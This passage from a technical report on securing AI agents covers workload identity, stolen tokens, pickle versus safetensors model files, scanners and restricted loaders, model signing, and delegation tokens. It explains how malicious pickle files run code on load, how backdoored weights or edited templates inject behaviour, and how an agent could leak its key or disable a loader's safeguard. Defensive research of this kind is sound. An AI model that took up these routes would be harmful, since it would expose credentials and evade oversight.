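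The analysts based the rankings on their own judgement rather than on observed attacks. The analysis also left out node attestation and assumed that administrators had set up each helper's identity by hand, so it did not assess the step that all later identities depend on. Vega's January 2020 assessment took almost all of its security analysis from the same work, so it is not an independent check.

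### Authorisation still needs a policy

Workload attestation checks the process but not the text the process has read, so it does not detect prompt injection. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that workload identity proves a trusted process is connected but does not guarantee what it will do next.

SPIFFE and SPIRE also leave all authorisation to other software. A service that accepts every valid SVID in its trust domain is open to every workload in the company until somebody writes a rule listing which names to admit. With such a rule, an administrator can cut off one program without disturbing the others, which a shared finance key does not allow.

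Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) shows how to separate identity from authorisation, using agents that summarise and review documents. A newly deployed agent called "summarizer-everything" would have no access to any document, because a separate policy sets permissions by mapping each agent's name to the departments whose documents it may read. An administrator can narrow an agent's access by editing one line of the policy, without restarting the agent. The demonstration also passes along the name of the user the agent is acting for.

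Feldman and colleagues warn against building permissions into workload names. If the ledger admitted every workload whose name began with `finance/`, anyone allowed to register workloads under that prefix could grant access to the ledger without changing the ledger's rules.

### How long a stolen token works

Workloads sometimes use an SVID that is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text, instead of a certificate. They need one when a load balancer or similar device sits between them and ends the TLS connection. A JWT-SVID is a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it until it expires.

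Suppose a token lasts for a time L and a thief copies it at a random moment. If its age at that moment is t, the time remaining is L − t, and every age from 0 to L is equally likely. The average time remaining is therefore

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2.

For a one-hour token, that is 30 minutes. The chance that the token will work for at least another ten minutes is 50/60, or about 83%.

The average applies only if the workload uses each token until it expires. If the workload replaces a 60-minute token every 30 minutes, a thief who copies the current one can use it for between 30 and 60 minutes, or 45 on average. Replacing tokens early avoids interruptions but gives a thief more time to use a stolen one.

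Products differ widely in the credential lifetimes they allow. Teleport, which sells access-control software, issues JWT-SVIDs that last five minutes by default, whereas SPIRL lets customers of its identity product choose a lifetime between one and 168 hours. The table compares some of these lifetimes with that of a stored key that a company changes once a year. The last column assumes that an intruder controls the workload's machine for three days and leaves with the newest credential.

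| Credential | Average time left after one random theft | Total access after three days on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token | 2.5 minutes | 3 days and up to 5 minutes |
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 3 days and up to 1 hour |
| 168-hour token | 3.5 days | Up to 10 days |
| Stored key changed yearly | About 6 months | Until the next change |

A thief who steals a one-hour token once can use it for 1/8,760 as long as a yearly key. But an intruder who stays on the machine can request fresh tokens from the helper, because the requests come from the same process or one with the same properties. Cutting the token lifetime from an hour to five minutes shortens that intruder's access by at most 55 minutes out of 73 hours. To end the access, the company has to find and remove the intruder, or delete the workload's registration and wait for its last token to expire.

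Harm also does not grow evenly with time. A program could copy the invoices mailbox in well under 30 minutes. A stolen token can also give access that outlasts it. A thief who exchanges a five-minute token for cloud credentials that last an hour has access for that hour.

### Tokens bound to a private key

SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* specification limits the misuse of bearer tokens by requiring each one to name its audience, the services that may accept it. Suppose Alice sends Chuck a token that names both Bob and Chuck as its audience. Chuck can forward it to Bob and impersonate Alice. If the token named only Chuck, Bob would reject it. The specification therefore strongly recommends a single audience, but acknowledges that there will "always be a window of vulnerability" before a stolen token expires.

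Binding a token to a key removes most of the remaining risk from theft. The token contains the workload's public key, and the receiving service accepts it only with a fresh signature from the matching private key. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot produce that signature. Mutual TLS applies the same protection to certificates by requiring a signature when the two sides connect. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an internet standard from 2023, applies it to individual web requests. The client signs a proof that states the address, the type of request and the time, so a thief cannot reuse the proof in a request to another address.

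SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* is a newer token format that works in a similar way. Services must refuse the token if it arrives without proof that the sender holds the key. The specification compares it with the two older formats:

| Format | What a copy is worth without the private key | Usual or advised lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| X.509-SVID (certificate) | Nothing | Minutes to hours |
| JWT-SVID (bearer token) | Full use at the named audience until expiry | Seconds to a few minutes |
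| WIT-SVID (key-bound token) | Nothing | Minutes to hours |

Avirneni's sample JWT-SVID for Amazon's cloud lasts an hour, many times longer than SPIFFE advises for a bearer token. A key-bound token such as a WIT-SVID could safely last that long, but the receiving service has to support the format, which SPIFFE still lists as "incubating". *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how programs could use all three SVID formats to identify themselves to servers that follow OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access.

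The proof helps only if its details match the request and the service checks them. The WIT-SVID specification warns that a proof naming only the receiving service would let an attacker who intercepts it carry out many actions there. In the invoice agent's case, a proof covering the supplier and the amount would stop someone who intercepted a draft entry from changing either.

An AI agent complicates this because it may be able to read its own key. SPIRE's helper creates the private key on the machine and gives it to the workload. If an injected instruction tells the agent to send both the token and the key to an outside address, binding the token to the key gives no protection. The company could instead give the key to a proxy, a separate program that makes connections on the agent's behalf. Cappos and colleagues treated a workload and its proxy as one unit, since the two usually run within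 the same security boundary. Placing the proxy outside the agent's container would prevent the agent from leaking the key. The agent could still send harmful requests through the proxy, and they would reach the ledger under the agent's correct name.

### A stolen signing key

Short lifetimes and key-bound tokens both depend on the issuer's signing key being safe. A thief who copies that key can create a new private key and, on another machine, sign a certificate that attaches it to any name in the trust domain. This bypasses the helper that attests workloads. The thief can then reach any system that accepts identities from the domain and that they can connect to over the network. If they forged the payroll service's identity, the ledger would record their access under the real service's name.

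Removing the stolen key from every trust bundle makes identities forged with it fail, whatever their expiry dates. SPIRE also limits the damage by replacing its signing keys regularly. An older edition of SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives them a default lifetime of 24 hours, so a thief who copied one at a random moment could use it for about 12 hours on average. An intruder who still controlled the server would obtain the next key too. If the server's signing certificate comes from a longer-lived certificate authority elsewhere in the company, a thief with that authority's key could forge identities for much longer.

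The Update Framework can require several key holders to approve a change, but each SPIRE server can sign any identity in its trust domain on its own. Adding servers for reliability therefore gives an attacker more places to steal a key. Dividing the company into several trust domains, each with its own authority, limits which identities an attacker can forge with one stolen key.

Investigators could detect forged identities by comparing those that services accepted with those that the server issued. The WIT-SVID format supports this with an optional serial number that both sides can log. But two copies of a workload on one machine may share a number, so investigators can't always use it to tell which copy made a request. The server's records may also be missing, because the current edition of SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists audit logging as off by default.

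### Evidence of effect and adoption

The strongest claims for workload identity come from people who build or sell it. Feldman and colleagues write that SPIRE has no credentials that attackers can easily steal or misuse. They include this claim in a list of arguments for winning over security teams, and elsewhere in their book they warn that SPIFFE's bearer tokens are "fundamentally vulnerable to replay attacks". Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which employed four of the twelve authors, sponsored the book. Avirneni likewise argues from the design that short-lived identities reduce leaks and limit what a compromised build job can do. Counts of intrusions before and after a company adopted SPIRE would be better evidence.

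Feldman and colleagues include accounts by practitioners at Uber, Pinterest, ByteDance, Anthem and Square, which show that large companies have used the system. But their book promotes SPIRE, so it is unlikely to feature companies that tried it and gave up. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources on agent identity and rated SPIFFE and a related internet standards effort as ready for production use, but noted that neither provides authorisation.

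Otsuka and colleagues also cite survey figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secrets that a program sends with each request. The share using workload identity for agents may be smaller than 21.9%, since an organisation could give each agent its own identity and still have it use a stored key. Another analysis they cite covered 27 million non-human identities in companies and found 144 for every human one. These figures show how common the problem is but do not measure how well workload identity solves it.

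The work of setting up SPIRE may explain some of the slow uptake. A deployment needs a helper on every machine that runs an identified workload, an accurate entry for each workload, and changes to programs or proxies to use the certificates. Aembit writes that the gap between the standard and a working result is "wider than most teams expect", though it sells a workload access product.

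## Model files that run code and formats that do not, 2022 to 2026

Workload attestation checks which process is requesting an identity, but not what that process has loaded, so code that gets inside the process can use its identity. On a machine that runs AI models, that code can come from the model file itself, because some common formats let a file run code when a program opens it.

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers publish models on hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Saving a model turns the objects in a program's memory into a file. Loading the file rebuilds those objects, a process called deserialisation. Most AI developers work in the programming language Python, whose built-in format for saving objects is pickle. PyTorch, the leading library for building models, uses pickle.

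### How loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a program that Python runs on a small virtual machine, as *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes. The machine follows the file's instructions one by one and keeps intermediate results in a pile called a stack. Most instructions add something simple to the stack, such as a number or text. At the stop instruction, the machine returns the object on top of the stack to the program that opened the file.

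That would be enough for a list of numbers. But programmers also save objects of types they have defined themselves, and Python needs some way to rebuild those. Pickle therefore has instructions that import a function by name and others that call it. If a library has its own type for a table of weights, loading goes roughly like this:

1. The machine imports the library's function for rebuilding such a table.
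2. It puts the function's inputs on the stack.
3. It calls the function and puts the result on the stack in place of the inputs.

The format does not limit the first step to functions that rebuild models. Whoever writes the file chooses which function to name, and Python's standard library includes functions that delete files or start other programs. The call happens during loading, before anyone has used the model. The file can still produce a working model afterwards, so the user may notice nothing.

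People have publicised this danger since 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues, and Python's documentation warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources. Researchers have still found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. Some collected details about the victim's machine or stole credentials. Others opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can run commands.

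### What the code inherits

The code has the permissions of the process that loaded it, so on the invoice company's model server it could read the key to the document store. If the server runs in a cloud, the code could also request the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service.

It also has the server's network access. An internal database that accepts connections only from the company's own machines would accept one from the model server. A firewall that blocks incoming connections would not stop a reverse shell, because the connection starts inside the network.

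Workload identity helps little at this point, because the SPIRE helper would keep renewing the server's identity as long as the code kept running there.

### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a model file format that leaves no room for executable instructions. A file has three parts: the length of the header, the header, and the model's numbers. The length is a 64-bit whole number with its lowest byte first. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, or grid of numbers.

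Take a file with a single tensor named "w", which has two rows and two columns. Its numbers are of type float32, so each takes four bytes, and the tensor takes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. The header is

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

This is 57 characters long. The format allows spaces at the end, and seven of them bring the header to 64 bytes.

| Bytes | Content | In this file |
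|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Length of the header | 64, stored as 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 in hexadecimal |
| 8 to 71 | Header | The text above and seven spaces |
| 72 to 87 | Numbers | Four float32 values of four bytes each |

The offsets 0 and 16 are measured from the start of the numbers, so the tensor occupies bytes 72 through 87, the last 16 bytes of the file. To load it, a program reads the first eight bytes, which give the header's length as 64 bytes, then reads the header and copies the next 16 bytes into memory as numbers. It can check that the offsets span exactly the number of bytes that the shape and type require. It never imports or calls a function named in the file.

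The same arithmetic works on real models such as GPT-2, an early language model. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* prints part of GPT-2's header, which lists a tensor with 768 float32 values that runs from offset 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. That is 3,072 bytes, or 768 × 4. The documentation's example program downloads only the first eight bytes and the header, so a user can list a model's contents without downloading the weights.

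In the reach graph, a server that loads only safetensors files no longer runs code from model weights. Scanning model files cannot guarantee this.

### What a safe weights file leaves open

The safetensors format avoids running code by limiting what a file can contain. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* that a safetensors file cannot hold the model's architecture, meaning the order and kind of calculations that use the weights. The program that loads the file must get the architecture from somewhere else.

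The code for well-known model architectures is already in a library on the user's machine. For a new architecture, the model's author often supplies Python files alongside the weights, and the library runs them only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Those files run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so they can carry the same malicious code as a pickle file. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including that of DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025.

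Custom code can also reintroduce pickle, because a repository that publishes its weights in safetensors can still open a pickle file while loading them. Siddiq and colleagues ran an automatic checker over the Hugging Face code, and unsafe deserialisation made up about 65% of the weaknesses it classified. They also ran four of the usual malware and model scanners, which mainly examine model files, on the repositories. The scanners found nothing in the code that loading would run.

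Attackers can also use configuration files. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) cite research on malicious configurations that trigger code during loading, even when nobody has altered the model file. Templates, which wrap a user's message in standard text before it reaches the model, may do harm without any code. An attacker who edited the invoice model's template could add an instruction to every request, a form of prompt injection from inside the model's own package.

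The program that reads a safetensors file could also have bugs. If a file's header size were listed as larger than the machine's memory, a loader that didn't check the size might crash trying to allocate space for it. The risk is much lower than with pickle because the loader has very little to do, and Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure after independent audits.

No file format can exclude harmful behavior that a model has learned. Someone could train the invoice model to misread totals from one supplier and read all others correctly. The file would contain only valid numbers, which is why Google (2025) calls a model's weights "uninspectable". The invoice company would have to test the model on invoices with known totals, and even then it might never test one from the supplier that triggers the error.

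### How much pickle remains

Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month at ten points over about two years, ending in March 2025. At the last point, 44.9% still contained pickle files. Repositories with pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those went to repositories that also offered a safetensors version, and more than 400 million went to repositories that offered only pickle.

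These figures count repository downloads, so they don't show which file each user opened. Someone who downloaded a repository with both formats may never have loaded the pickle file. The growth in downloads also partly reflects the hub's growth, since the number of repositories in the study rose from 2,296 to 16,661.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). The earlier study included popular repositories of any age, while this one included only new ones, so the difference between 44.9% and 9.3% does not measure a one-year fall. The two results are consistent if most new models avoid pickle while people keep using the old ones. One of the newer files had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA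 and IBM.

Older models are slow to move to safetensors, even when a tool does the conversion. Hugging Face offers one that converts PyTorch files and sends the result to the model's owner, who can accept it with a click. Casey and colleagues collected more than 43,000 of these proposals and found that most owners ignored them, though many of the conversions that did happen came from the tool.

Public warnings have not kept risky models out of use. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged and found 3,757 of them mentioned in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. Being flagged doesn't make a model malicious, and the most mentioned one was a test file from Hugging Face itself. Another, a small text classifier flagged for its pickle file, appeared in 449 projects. Other developers had built 24 models on it, and only four of those had moved to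 safetensors.

### Scanners

A company that has to accept pickle files can scan them before loading them. A scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and checks which functions they name. ModelScan flags functions on a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling flags everything except a short list of harmless ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches.

A function's name often doesn't show whether a model file is malicious. Python's `getattr` function, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Image-recognition models from the company Ultralytics use it when they load, and an attacker could use it to get a function that a scanner would have blocked by name. A scanner that flags `getattr` will therefore reject many harmless models, but ignoring it would leave this attack open.

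Scanners also have to interpret the file exactly as Python will, which is difficult because pickle has no written specification. Python includes two tools that load pickle files and one that analyses them, and scanners such as PickleScan rely on the analysis tool. Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, generated random pickle files, ran them through all three tools and compared the errors and the contents of memory. They found 14 differences, four of which could let a malicious file past a scanner. In one known trick, the file causes an error that stops the scanner but not the loader, which goes on to run the harmful code. Python's maintainers have released six fixes so far.

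A company can protect itself against that trick by refusing any file its scanner fails to read, but it will also refuse some harmless files.

### PyTorch's restricted loader and PickleBall

A restricted loader checks a file while loading it rather than in advance. It allows only functions on an approved list and stops if the file refers to any other. PyTorch added one, called the weights-only unpickler, in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

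The restricted loader's allowlist is short, and some ordinary models need more than it permits. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that the loader would refuse at least one model in 219 of them, or 15.4%. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Makers of other libraries have responded by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this whenever it loads a model, and its users may not know.

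The restricted loader has also failed outright. PyTorch's documentation described it as safe, but a researcher showed that a file could still run code, according to OSV's *PyTorch*, an entry in a public database of software flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists versions up to and including 2.5.1 as affected and version 2.6.0 as fixed. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Users who had followed the official advice were exposed until they upgraded. An approved list protects users only if the code enforcing it works, and a pickle loader has much more to enforce than a safetensors loader does.

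Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which tries to fit the list of approved functions to the model. It analyses the source code of the library that produced the model to work out which functions a genuine model of that type could need. When the file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Many models contain unused leftovers from training, and the placeholders allow those models to load.

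Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones:

| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that runs the file and watches it | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

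PickleBall's results varied widely between libraries. It loaded all 76 models from one popular text library but only 15 of 51 from the latest Ultralytics library. It also needed manual changes to the source code of five of the 16 libraries, which Kellas and colleagues attribute to the analysis software they built on.

Missing none of the 84 malicious models is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the true miss rate is zero. If the samples were a random draw from all malicious models, a tool that missed 3.5% of them would still have a 5% chance of catching all 84 (0.965⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05). The draw was not random, because earlier scanning studies had found 82 of the models on Hugging Face, and those 82 could not include malware that the studies' scanners overlooked. This probably inflates the scanners' results more than the loaders', because a loader can block an attack without recognising it.

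An attacker who knew which functions PickleBall permits could still try to combine them into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but left open whether one is possible.

### DITTO

DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, is a scanner that checks both which functions a file names and how it uses them. It uses the normal loading software to find the pickle instructions, then simulates the virtual machine that runs them without making any risky calls. Where the real virtual machine would call a function, DITTO records the function, its inputs and what happens to the result. It discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as either rebuilding a model or attacking the computer.

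Qin and colleagues assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, many of them from PickleBall's test set. One of PickleBall's malicious samples proved harmless on inspection, so one of PickleBall's 84 successes was a false alarm.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 seconds |
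| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.2 seconds |

The error rates cover only the files that each scanner could read. PickleScan's 0% therefore leaves out seven malicious files packed in a way that none of the three older scanners could open. A company that used PickleScan and let unreadable files through would have let in all seven.

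DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model that makes the judgement. The figures in the table come from a version of DeepSeek. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were demonstrations that did no real damage, such as printing a message. With a small Gemini model, it made no mistakes. A company that switched to a cheaper model could lose much of its protection without noticing.

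A scanner built on a language model is also open to prompt injection, since an attacker can write text into the file it examines. Qin and colleagues tested this once, with a note to ignore warnings, and DITTO still caught the attack. A single test is weak evidence of how DITTO would handle a determined attacker, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated injections might succeed.

### Banning pickle or scanning it

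Kellas and colleagues expect pickle to stay in use alongside safer formats because it can store almost any Python object and so many existing models depend on it. A company that banned pickle would lose access to some of those models. Developers who adapt large language models also often publish the weights in safetensors but their training settings in a small pickle file, which a ban would block too. Scanning lets people continue to use all of these files.

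But when malicious files are rare, a scanner can raise far more false alarms than real ones, and people who see many false warnings are likely to start ignoring warnings. Suppose one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious. A scanner that caught every malicious file but, like PickleScan, wrongly flagged 28.7% of harmless ones would raise about 288 alarms per 1,000 files, and only one would be real. With DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, it would raise about eight, which a person could check. Hugging Face's results suggest that users now face something close to the first case. Of 8,859 recent pickle files with a scan result, the site labelled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found that every one was harmless.

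Wrongly accepting a malicious model also does far more harm than wrongly refusing a harmless one, because it exposes the server's credentials, while a refusal means an engineer has to convert the model or find another. A ban on pickle is therefore the better rule for a server that holds credentials worth stealing, and it is practical because about 91% of popular new repositories contain no pickle. Scanning makes more sense for a hub such as Hugging Face, which hosts other people's files and can't just delete the old ones.

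A company that needs an old pickle model can convert it to safetensors. This requires loading the pickle file once, so the company should do it in a sandbox with no credentials or network connection, using PyTorch's restricted loader if the model allows. It can then copy the safetensors file to the server. Even if the pickle file ran code in the sandbox, that code would have no credentials to steal and no way to send data out, though it could still tamper with the weights.

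A company that bans model files that can run code has to enforce the ban on the server, because an AI agent that writes its own loading code could turn off the restricted loader or set `trust_remote_code` to get past an error message, as human programmers already do. Nguyen and colleagues found projects that set the option in the same line of code that loaded a flagged model. The ban should also cover datasets, because some dataset formats can run code too, a capability that played a part in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

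### Signing models

A safe format limits what a file can do but does not show who made it. An attacker who replaced the invoice model with one trained to misread totals would pass every check described so far, since both files would be valid safetensors. Model signing addresses this problem. On 4 April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a signing tool. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the tool works with models of any format and size. A specification followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as letting organisations verify that a model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it.

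The tool can sign through Sigstore, whose signature format *Sentry* (2025) also adopts for machine-learning files. To check a model, the user specifies the expected signer and the login service that should have confirmed the signer's identity, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights, then add or change templates and configuration files. An attacker can then alter the model's behaviour through those files while the signature on the weights stays valid. Signing the whole package would stop this attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do it. A signed pickle file can also be unsafe to open, just as the SolarWinds updates were unsafe to install despite their valid signatures.

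Some publishers have adopted signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF describes an integration with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, as an experiment in making signing easier for publishers. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, has published guidance with maturity levels for organisations that want to start signing.

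Signatures help only if users check them, and the little evidence on this is discouraging. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and looked for recurring patterns in the surrounding code. None included a check on where the model came from. Their method would have missed a check that only a few projects made, and developers who use flagged models may be less careful than most. The models also may not have been signed.

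## Credentials that name both the agent and its user, 2024 to 2026

A workload identity shows which program is calling, but not which person it is acting for or what task it is doing. That was enough for a payroll service that does the same job every night. An AI agent may work for one employee and, five minutes later, for another who may have different permissions. If an invoice agent requests last year's payments to a supplier from the ledger, the ledger must check whether the person behind the request is allowed to see them.

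### Impersonation and delegation

The easiest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's credential. Suppose Priya, an accounts clerk, gives the invoice agent her ledger password. The ledger treats each of the agent's requests as hers, which is impersonation. The agent can do everything Priya can, including approving small payments, although she wanted help only with draft entries. If the agent misbehaves, the company can't shut it out of the ledger without changing Priya's password. The ledger's log will also record the agent's actions as Priya's.

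*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, describes impersonation as common practice. Agents that operate a web browser are an especially hard case because they click the same buttons as the user, often in a session the user has already logged in to, and so bypass the permissions that a company sets for programs.

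In delegation, one party passes a limited part of its authority to another, and the credential still names both. The ledger can then apply a rule to the pair. For example, it can let Priya approve small payments but block the invoice agent from approving them on Priya's behalf.

### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth already lets a person give one program limited access to an account held elsewhere, such as a calendar that reads flight bookings from an airline. An authorisation server, which the airline trusts, issues the calendar a token. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an extension from 2020, lets a program trade one token for another that names both the user and the program. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

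1. Priya logs in and agrees that the agent may prepare ledger entries for her. The authorisation server issues a token that names her and is valid only at the agent.
2. The agent obtains a token for its own workload identity.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server. It also states which service it wants to call and what it wants to do there.
4. The server checks the signatures and expiry dates. It then looks up whether this agent may act for Priya and whether Priya has the permissions requested.
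5. The server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the ledger.
6. The ledger checks the new token and applies its own rules to the request.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | `priya` | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` (actor) | `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent` | The program making the request |
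| `aud` (audience) | `ledger` | The only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `entries:read drafts:create` | The permitted operations |
| `exp` (expiry) | `1772445900` | 10:05 on 2 March 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 |

In step 4, the server should grant only the permissions in U ∩ A ∩ R, where U is the set of things Priya may do, A is the set the agent may do for anyone, and R is the set the agent has requested. Priya may approve small payments, but A does not include approvals, so the agent can't get that permission by requesting it. The standard leaves this policy to whoever runs the server, and a server that checked only U would let the agent approve small payments.

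Suppose the invoice agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent that looks for duplicate invoices. The invoice agent exchanges its token again, this time for one with the scope `entries:read` and an expiry of 10:02. Priya remains the subject, the sub-agent becomes the actor, and the invoice agent's name moves to a nested field inside `act`. The sub-agent can search the ledger for three minutes but can't create an entry.

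Under the 2020 standard, the ledger bases its decision on the subject and the latest actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. An untrustworthy agent in the middle of the chain will therefore not cause it to refuse a request, so the authorisation server has to catch such an agent when it makes the exchange. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to OpenID Connect, is stricter. It requires systems to validate the whole chain and to ensure at each step that nobody passes on more permissions than they hold.

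A token that names both the agent and Priya does not show that the agent is doing what she wanted. If the agent enters a false amount because of a supplier's email, every field in the token is still correct.

### A delegation that the user signs

In token exchange, the ledger relies on the authorisation server to confirm that Priya agreed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed that users sign the delegation themselves. The design has three tokens. The first is the ordinary one that a login service issues for a user. The second describes the agent and can include its capabilities and known limitations. The third, the delegation token, contains the limits and expiry of the permission and references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes. Priya signs it, so nobody can alter the limits or attach them to a different agent without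 invalidating her signature.

South and colleagues give an example of why a service might want the agent's description. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's credentials, and the portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received a description of this limitation, it could have requested a human review.

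They also considered how a user should set the limits. Plain language is easiest, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things to the user and the model. They therefore distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a named folder or database. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because it can list the resources. Even if an attacker tricks the model, the agent can't open a folder if the file system denies it access.

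As a compromise, South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's instruction into formal rules, which the user then reviews. Priya might write, "Handle Northgate Paper's invoices, but stay out of payroll." The model would turn this into rules that let the agent read the invoices mailbox and create drafts in Northgate's account, but explicitly deny it access to the payroll database. South and colleagues left the accuracy of such translations to future work. The review could also fail because, as they acknowledge, people who see too many permission requests start approving them without reading them.

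### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server every time an agent passes on part of a job. An agent that starts fifty sub-agents has to make fifty calls, and none of the sub-agents can begin while the server is down. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, avoid this because anyone who holds one can make a more restricted version without contacting the issuer.

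A macaroon has an identifier, a list of restrictions and a short code that protects them. The code comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a piece of text. Nobody can compute the result without the key, or work backwards from the result to the key. Suppose the ledger has a secret key k and issues the invoice agent a macaroon with the identifier n and one restriction, r₁, which allows only reading entries and creating drafts. The ledger computes

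s₀ = HMAC(k, n) and s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁),

and gives the agent n, r₁ and s₁. It does not give the agent k or s₀.

To make a token for the duplicate checker, the agent adds r₂, "read only, and only Northgate Paper's account", and r₃, "before 10:02". It uses each code as the key for the next:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, r₂) and s₃ = HMAC(s₂, r₃).

The sub-agent receives n, the three restrictions and s₃. When it calls the ledger, the ledger repeats the calculation from k and compares the result with s₃. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

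If the sub-agent deletes r₃ to get more time, it needs s₂ to match the shorter list, which it can't work out from s₃. It can add a fourth restriction, but this never helps it. Adding "may create drafts" would make the token require each request to be both read-only and a draft, so the ledger would refuse everything.

This protection depends on the sub-agent never seeing the invoice agent's own macaroon. If both agents run on one machine and share a folder, the sub-agent may be able to copy s₁ and use the wider token. A macaroon is also a bearer token unless one of its restrictions requires proof of who is presenting it.

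| | Sub-agent's token from an exchange | Sub-agent's macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The authorisation server | The invoice agent |
| Access in this example | Read any entry until 10:02 | Read Northgate's entries until 10:02 |
| Names it contains | Priya, the sub-agent and the invoice agent | Only those that someone wrote into the identifier or a restriction |
| Who can check it | Any service with the server's public key | Only a service that holds k |

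A service that holds k can also issue new macaroons, so a company wouldn't want to share k among many services. A newer format, Biscuit, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to issue one.

Cancelling a permission is harder with these formats. South writes that if a user withdraws an agent's access, there is no clear way to notify everyone who holds a narrower copy. With token exchange, the server can at least refuse further exchanges and wait for existing tokens to expire. South suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used, which would limit the harm from a late cancellation. For macaroons, the ledger would have to count the uses of all copies together under the original identifier. If it counted each copy separately, an agent limited to 20 reads could make five copies and get 100 reads.

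The cryptography also does not choose the restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a research system that combines macaroons with permissions selected by their meaning, and note that this selection may depend on a model. If the model chooses too broad a permission at the start, the macaroon will enforce only that broad limit.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

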